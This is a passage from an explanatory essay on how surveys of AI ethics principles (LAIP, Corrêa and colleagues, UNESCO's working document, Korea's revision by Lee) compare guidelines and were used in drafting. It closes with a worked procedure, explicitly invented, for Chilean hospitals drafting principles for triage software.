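Fjeld and colleagues describe a subtler case, on consent to the use of personal data. A Chinese white paper on AI standards proposes redefining informed consent for AI and regulating systems that could infer more about people than they agreed to disclose. India's national strategy focuses more on people who consent without understanding what they are agreeing to, and recommends a public education campaign. The two texts are compatible, but the Chinese proposal would require companies to change what their systems do, while the Indian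 one is mainly about informing users better.

Younas could accept most of these examples, since on that account "what matters is not identical framing" but a shared recognition of the questions. Read that way, the claim is plausible and fairly modest. The surveys show that drafters in many places consider privacy, fairness and accountability important enough to mention, but not that they would decide a particular case the same way, which is the agreement a regulator or an engineer needs.

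Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine suggests what would have to change. Medical ethics also relies on a few broad principles, and doctors disagree about what "health" means. But medicine has a common aim, the patient's welfare, and a long professional history. It also has ethics committees and licensing boards that work out what the principles require in difficult cases and can punish those who ignore them. In 2019 AI development had nothing comparable, so each developer had to decide what "fair" meant.

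## How have researchers and drafters used such comparisons?

The best-documented use of LAIP is as a source of documents for larger surveys. The evidence that its comparisons influenced new AI principles is mostly circumstantial, although UNESCO and South Korea both compared existing principles before writing their own.

### A source of documents for surveys

Corrêa and colleagues combined LAIP's 90 documents with the 167 in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, removed duplicates and searched the web for more, ending up with 200 guidelines. The inventory has only two entries under China, one of them from a United Nations University institute, while the final sample has 11 Chinese documents, so most of those presumably came from LAIP or the web search.

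The team used LAIP's documents but not its keyword counts. Ten researchers divided up the documents, read them, and recorded each one's issuer, country, date, principles and definitions. One member then reviewed all the coding and merged principles that overlapped. A principle stayed separate if it appeared more than ten times and didn't fit into another category. This left 17 principles, among them children's rights, labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness, which LAIP doesn't have as topics.

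The most common principles were much the same as in earlier surveys. Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which the team treated as one principle, appeared in 78% of the documents, and privacy in 69%. Transparency, fairness and accountability made up the rest of the top five. In Asian documents, beneficence (74%) narrowly replaced accountability (70%) in the top five.

Companies most often named the principle that combines reliability and safety (87.5%), governments named transparency (89.5%), and civil society groups named fairness (88.2%). The company figure fits poorly with the LAIP paper's complaint that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously, though a company could be counted under the combined principle by promising only a reliable product.

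The review doesn't show how many documents mention AGI. About 2% dealt mainly with long-term risks such as superintelligent AI. Another 52% combined short-term and long-term concerns, but that category also includes documents about job losses or the environment.

The 200 documents come from 37 countries, but Western Europe and North America produced 132 of them, or two thirds. Latin America produced seven, and Africa and India one each. Corrêa and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to their search, which covered five languages and only guidelines. They note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had laws on data protection and privacy, which a search for guidelines would miss. It is unclear whether anyone read Chinese originals, because their 2022 preprint includes Chinese among the languages and the 2023 article doesn't.

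The earlier surveys did not publish their full datasets, but this team did, including the words each document uses to define its principles. The dataset is probably more useful to a drafter than the percentages.

### Drafting new principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, five months after the LAIP paper appeared. Zeng was the lead drafter, and the endorsers included Peking University, Tsinghua University and Zeng's own institute. Seven of the 15 principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance.

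The Beijing text does very well on LAIP's own test. It contains hand-chosen keywords for nine of the ten topics, and its call for systems to be "accountable" would cover the tenth if the expanded keyword list includes that word.

The text also responds, at least in part, to the gaps that Zeng and colleagues had named. Besides the clause on AGI, it has a clause on harmony. This clause is mainly about cooperation, but it refers to a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", a phrase Zeng used in 2020 as another name for harmony, including harmony between humans and AI. The clause itself gives AI systems no interests or standing.

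Timing and shared authorship are the only firm links between LAIP and the Beijing text, and they don't prove that the comparison shaped it. The version published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance doesn't mention LAIP, and Zeng's slides present the two projects side by side without connecting them. The Beijing text also has clauses on employment and the natural environment, for which LAIP had no topics, so its drafters also drew on something else. Someone who had recently sorted 27 documents into ten topics would probably have all ten in mind when writing another document, but that is a guess about how Zeng worked.

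The link to China's national principles is weaker still. Yang writes in *Ethical A.I. in China* that Zeng attended the first meeting of the national AI governance committee in March 2019, and that the committee published eight principles that June. The first, "Harmony and Human-friendly", sounds like the LAIP paper's third recommendation, but none of the eight headings mentions AGI or long-term planning. Yang also credits Zeng's centre with contributing to China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, but doesn't describe LAIP as a source for any of them.

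UNESCO left a better record of how it used comparison. Its *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) is a working document for the expert group that was about to write the first draft. Zeng was a member of that group, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A long table in the document lists the principles that UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science proposed in 2019. Under each, it gives the wording of similar principles from other organisations. It then adds principles that the commission had left out.

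UNESCO's comparison found that existing documents gave little or no attention to protecting the environment, so it suggested making this one of three "foundational values", alongside human rights and leaving no one behind. The working document also warned that shared terms had different meanings. "Responsibility", for example, could mean having caused a result or having to bear its consequences, and one doesn't imply the other. According to the document, identifying the principles was comparatively easy, and the hardest task was to clarify what they meant and make them work in practice.

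The reading list that UNESCO recommended to the group may have drawn on LAIP. It includes 20 of LAIP's original 27 entries, counting later versions, and one of these is the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles from Zeng's institute. Some titles also match the LAIP paper's wording. For example, both lists omit the opening words "The Ethics of Code" from the title of Sage's principles. Whoever compiled the list could have worked from LAIP, or Zeng could have suggested documents. The part of the list that contains most of these entries includes the Harvard survey but not LAIP.

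### Revising Korea's principles

South Korea compared existing principles before writing its own in 2020. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government drew 15 candidate principles from 25 earlier studies, and that expert reviewers then reduced the list to ten. The reviewers merged openness and inclusiveness into diversity, and controllability into safety. They dropped well-being because it was too abstract, and robustness because the technology of the time couldn't reliably achieve it.

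Lee repeated the exercise for a revision, at a time when Korea was bringing its new AI law into force. Five experts, four of them professors of management information systems, worked through 37 sources from 2016 to 2025. In the first round they grouped similar terms into 17 principles, using the survey by Jobin and colleagues as a guide. In the second they recorded how many terms each source had under each principle, and in the third they settled their disagreements by discussion. Lee then compared the results from before and after 2020 and proposed 14 principles for Korea: the existing ten, plus well-being, robustness, controllability and sustainability. (The article's conclusion lists responsibility in place of robustness, apparently by mistake, since accountability is already one of the ten.)

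The revision was easier because the reviewers had recorded in 2020 why they dropped robustness. Lee could argue that their reason no longer held now that the technology had improved.

The counts are less convincing because Lee includes surveys alongside documents that those surveys already summarised. Lee includes the list of 11 principles from Jobin and colleagues twice, once from their survey and once from a 2021 paper that adopted it. The five principles based on medical ethics appear three times in the same way. The Asilomar principles also appear twice, dated 2017 and 2025, with the same web address. The experts coded these two entries differently, listing "safety" among the terms for only one, which suggests the coding was not very consistent.

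Double counting matters most for sustainability, the only addition that wasn't among Korea's 15 candidates in 2020. Lee counts three mentions before 2020 and six from 2020 onwards, and takes this as a sign of growing concern. But three of the six appear to come from Hagendorff's 2020 survey, which reviewed guidelines from 2016 to 2019. A fourth comes from the 2021 paper that reused the list by Jobin and colleagues. The other two seem to come from papers whose lists include "societal and environmental well-being", which closely matches a heading in the European Union's 2019 guidelines. All six may go back to documents written before 2020, so the count is poor evidence that drafters' priorities changed. Sustainability could still deserve a place, and Lee points to the energy that AI consumes.

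The sample is also narrow for a ranking that Lee describes as universal. The table includes no Chinese set of principles, although Lee discusses China's 2023 rules on generative AI elsewhere in the article. It lists no issuers from Africa, Latin America or India either.

Lee supplemented the comparison with a survey of 144 people who develop or plan AI systems, mostly in their twenties and at smaller companies. They rated each of Korea's ten principles higher for importance than for implementation, a gap that comparing documents could not have revealed. Accountability, privacy and safety were among those they considered important but poorly implemented. Lee also concedes that the study was meant to streamline the guidelines but made the list longer.

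### Does a common core favour the people who wrote it?

Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, doubts that drafters should look for a common core. Five surveys of AI principles, including LAIP's, had used different documents and methods and found different themes. Combining the surveys wouldn't resolve this, because somebody would still have to decide which ones to include and how to merge them. Later work supports this, since Corrêa and colleagues and Lee each ended up with 17 principles, but their lists differ. Only Corrêa and colleagues include children's rights and truthfulness, and only Lee includes a ban on military abuse.

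Dotan's other objection is that if everyone adopted the themes these documents share, a small elite's priorities would become the rule for everyone else. Most of the documents come from North America and Europe, men wrote most of those with named authors, and the people whom AI systems affect probably had little say. Dotan also relies on the differences between sectors that LAIP reports, which are weak evidence, but the geographical imbalance is real and persists in the larger sample from 2023.

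A drafter can use a comparison to find omissions without treating the most common principles as compulsory. UNESCO, for example, proposed a principle on the environment because other documents had neglected it. A drafter looking only for principles that the documents shared would have left it out.

This reply is limited because a comparison can't reveal a concern that appears in none of the documents, and a rare principle isn't good merely because it is rare. UNESCO argued for the environment on other grounds, including international climate agreements and the fact that some societies don't regard people as separate from nature. Drafters who want to answer Dotan's objection also have to consult the people their principles will affect.

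### A procedure for drafters

Suppose a group of public hospitals in Chile wants principles for software that recommends which emergency patients to treat first. Its draft has four principles: patients' data stays private, the software treats patients fairly, staff are responsible for its recommendations, and the software is transparent. The hospitals and their results are invented, but the other documents are real.

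1. Define the scope. The draft covers software that ranks emergency patients, but not medical research or the hospitals' appointment chatbot. Settling this first makes it easier to decide later which omissions matter.

2. Sample across regions and languages. The drafter sets a limit of ten documents from Europe and North America in a sample of 30, since an unplanned search would probably return twice that many. The sample includes a Spanish-language declaration from the Latin American group IA Latam, China's national principles, and medical guidance such as that of Britain's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Where a region has few guidelines, the drafter looks for laws.

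3. Remove duplicates. The same text can appear under two names. AlgorithmWatch's inventory lists one Internet Society paper twice, and UNESCO's table treats the AI principles of the G20 and the OECD as the same. Surveys help to find documents, but the drafter leaves them out of the count. This reduces the 30 documents to 26.

4. Match by software. For each principle in the draft, the software finds the most similar passages in the other documents. It also lists the passages that resemble nothing in the draft, which point to possible omissions. Here, 14 documents have a passage on human control, which the draft doesn't mention.

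5. Read the passages. Three of the 14 turn out to be about weapons, so 11 remain. The drafter also searches by hand for a few subjects on which the software found nothing, in case it missed them.

6. Record differences in meaning. Corrêa and colleagues found that the Internet Society linked fairness to economic opportunities for everyone, while New Zealand's AI Forum defined it as not causing unjust harm. The draft's "fairly" could mean either. "Responsible" is ambiguous too, because it could refer to the doctor who makes the decision or to whoever compensates a patient after a mistake.

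7. Justify each addition or omission. The drafter writes down the reasons, as Korea's reviewers did, so that a later revision can check whether they still hold.

The drafter's notes might then look like this:

| Subject | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Keep | The draft and the other documents mean much the same thing |
| Fairness | Reword: patients with equally urgent needs get equal priority, whatever their income or address | "Fairly" had at least two meanings |
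| Responsibility | Split: the doctor on duty makes the decision, and the hospital group compensates patients for errors | The draft did not specify who would pay |
| Transparency | Reword: staff can see which symptoms led to a ranking | The draft did not specify what to disclose, or to whom |
| Human control | Add: staff can override the software | It is relevant in an emergency, and 11 documents include it |
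| Energy use | Leave out | The hospitals' purchasing rules already cover it |
| AGI | Leave out | It is outside the scope |
| Patients without medical records | Add: missing records never lower a patient's priority | No document mentions them, but a nurse raised the problem |
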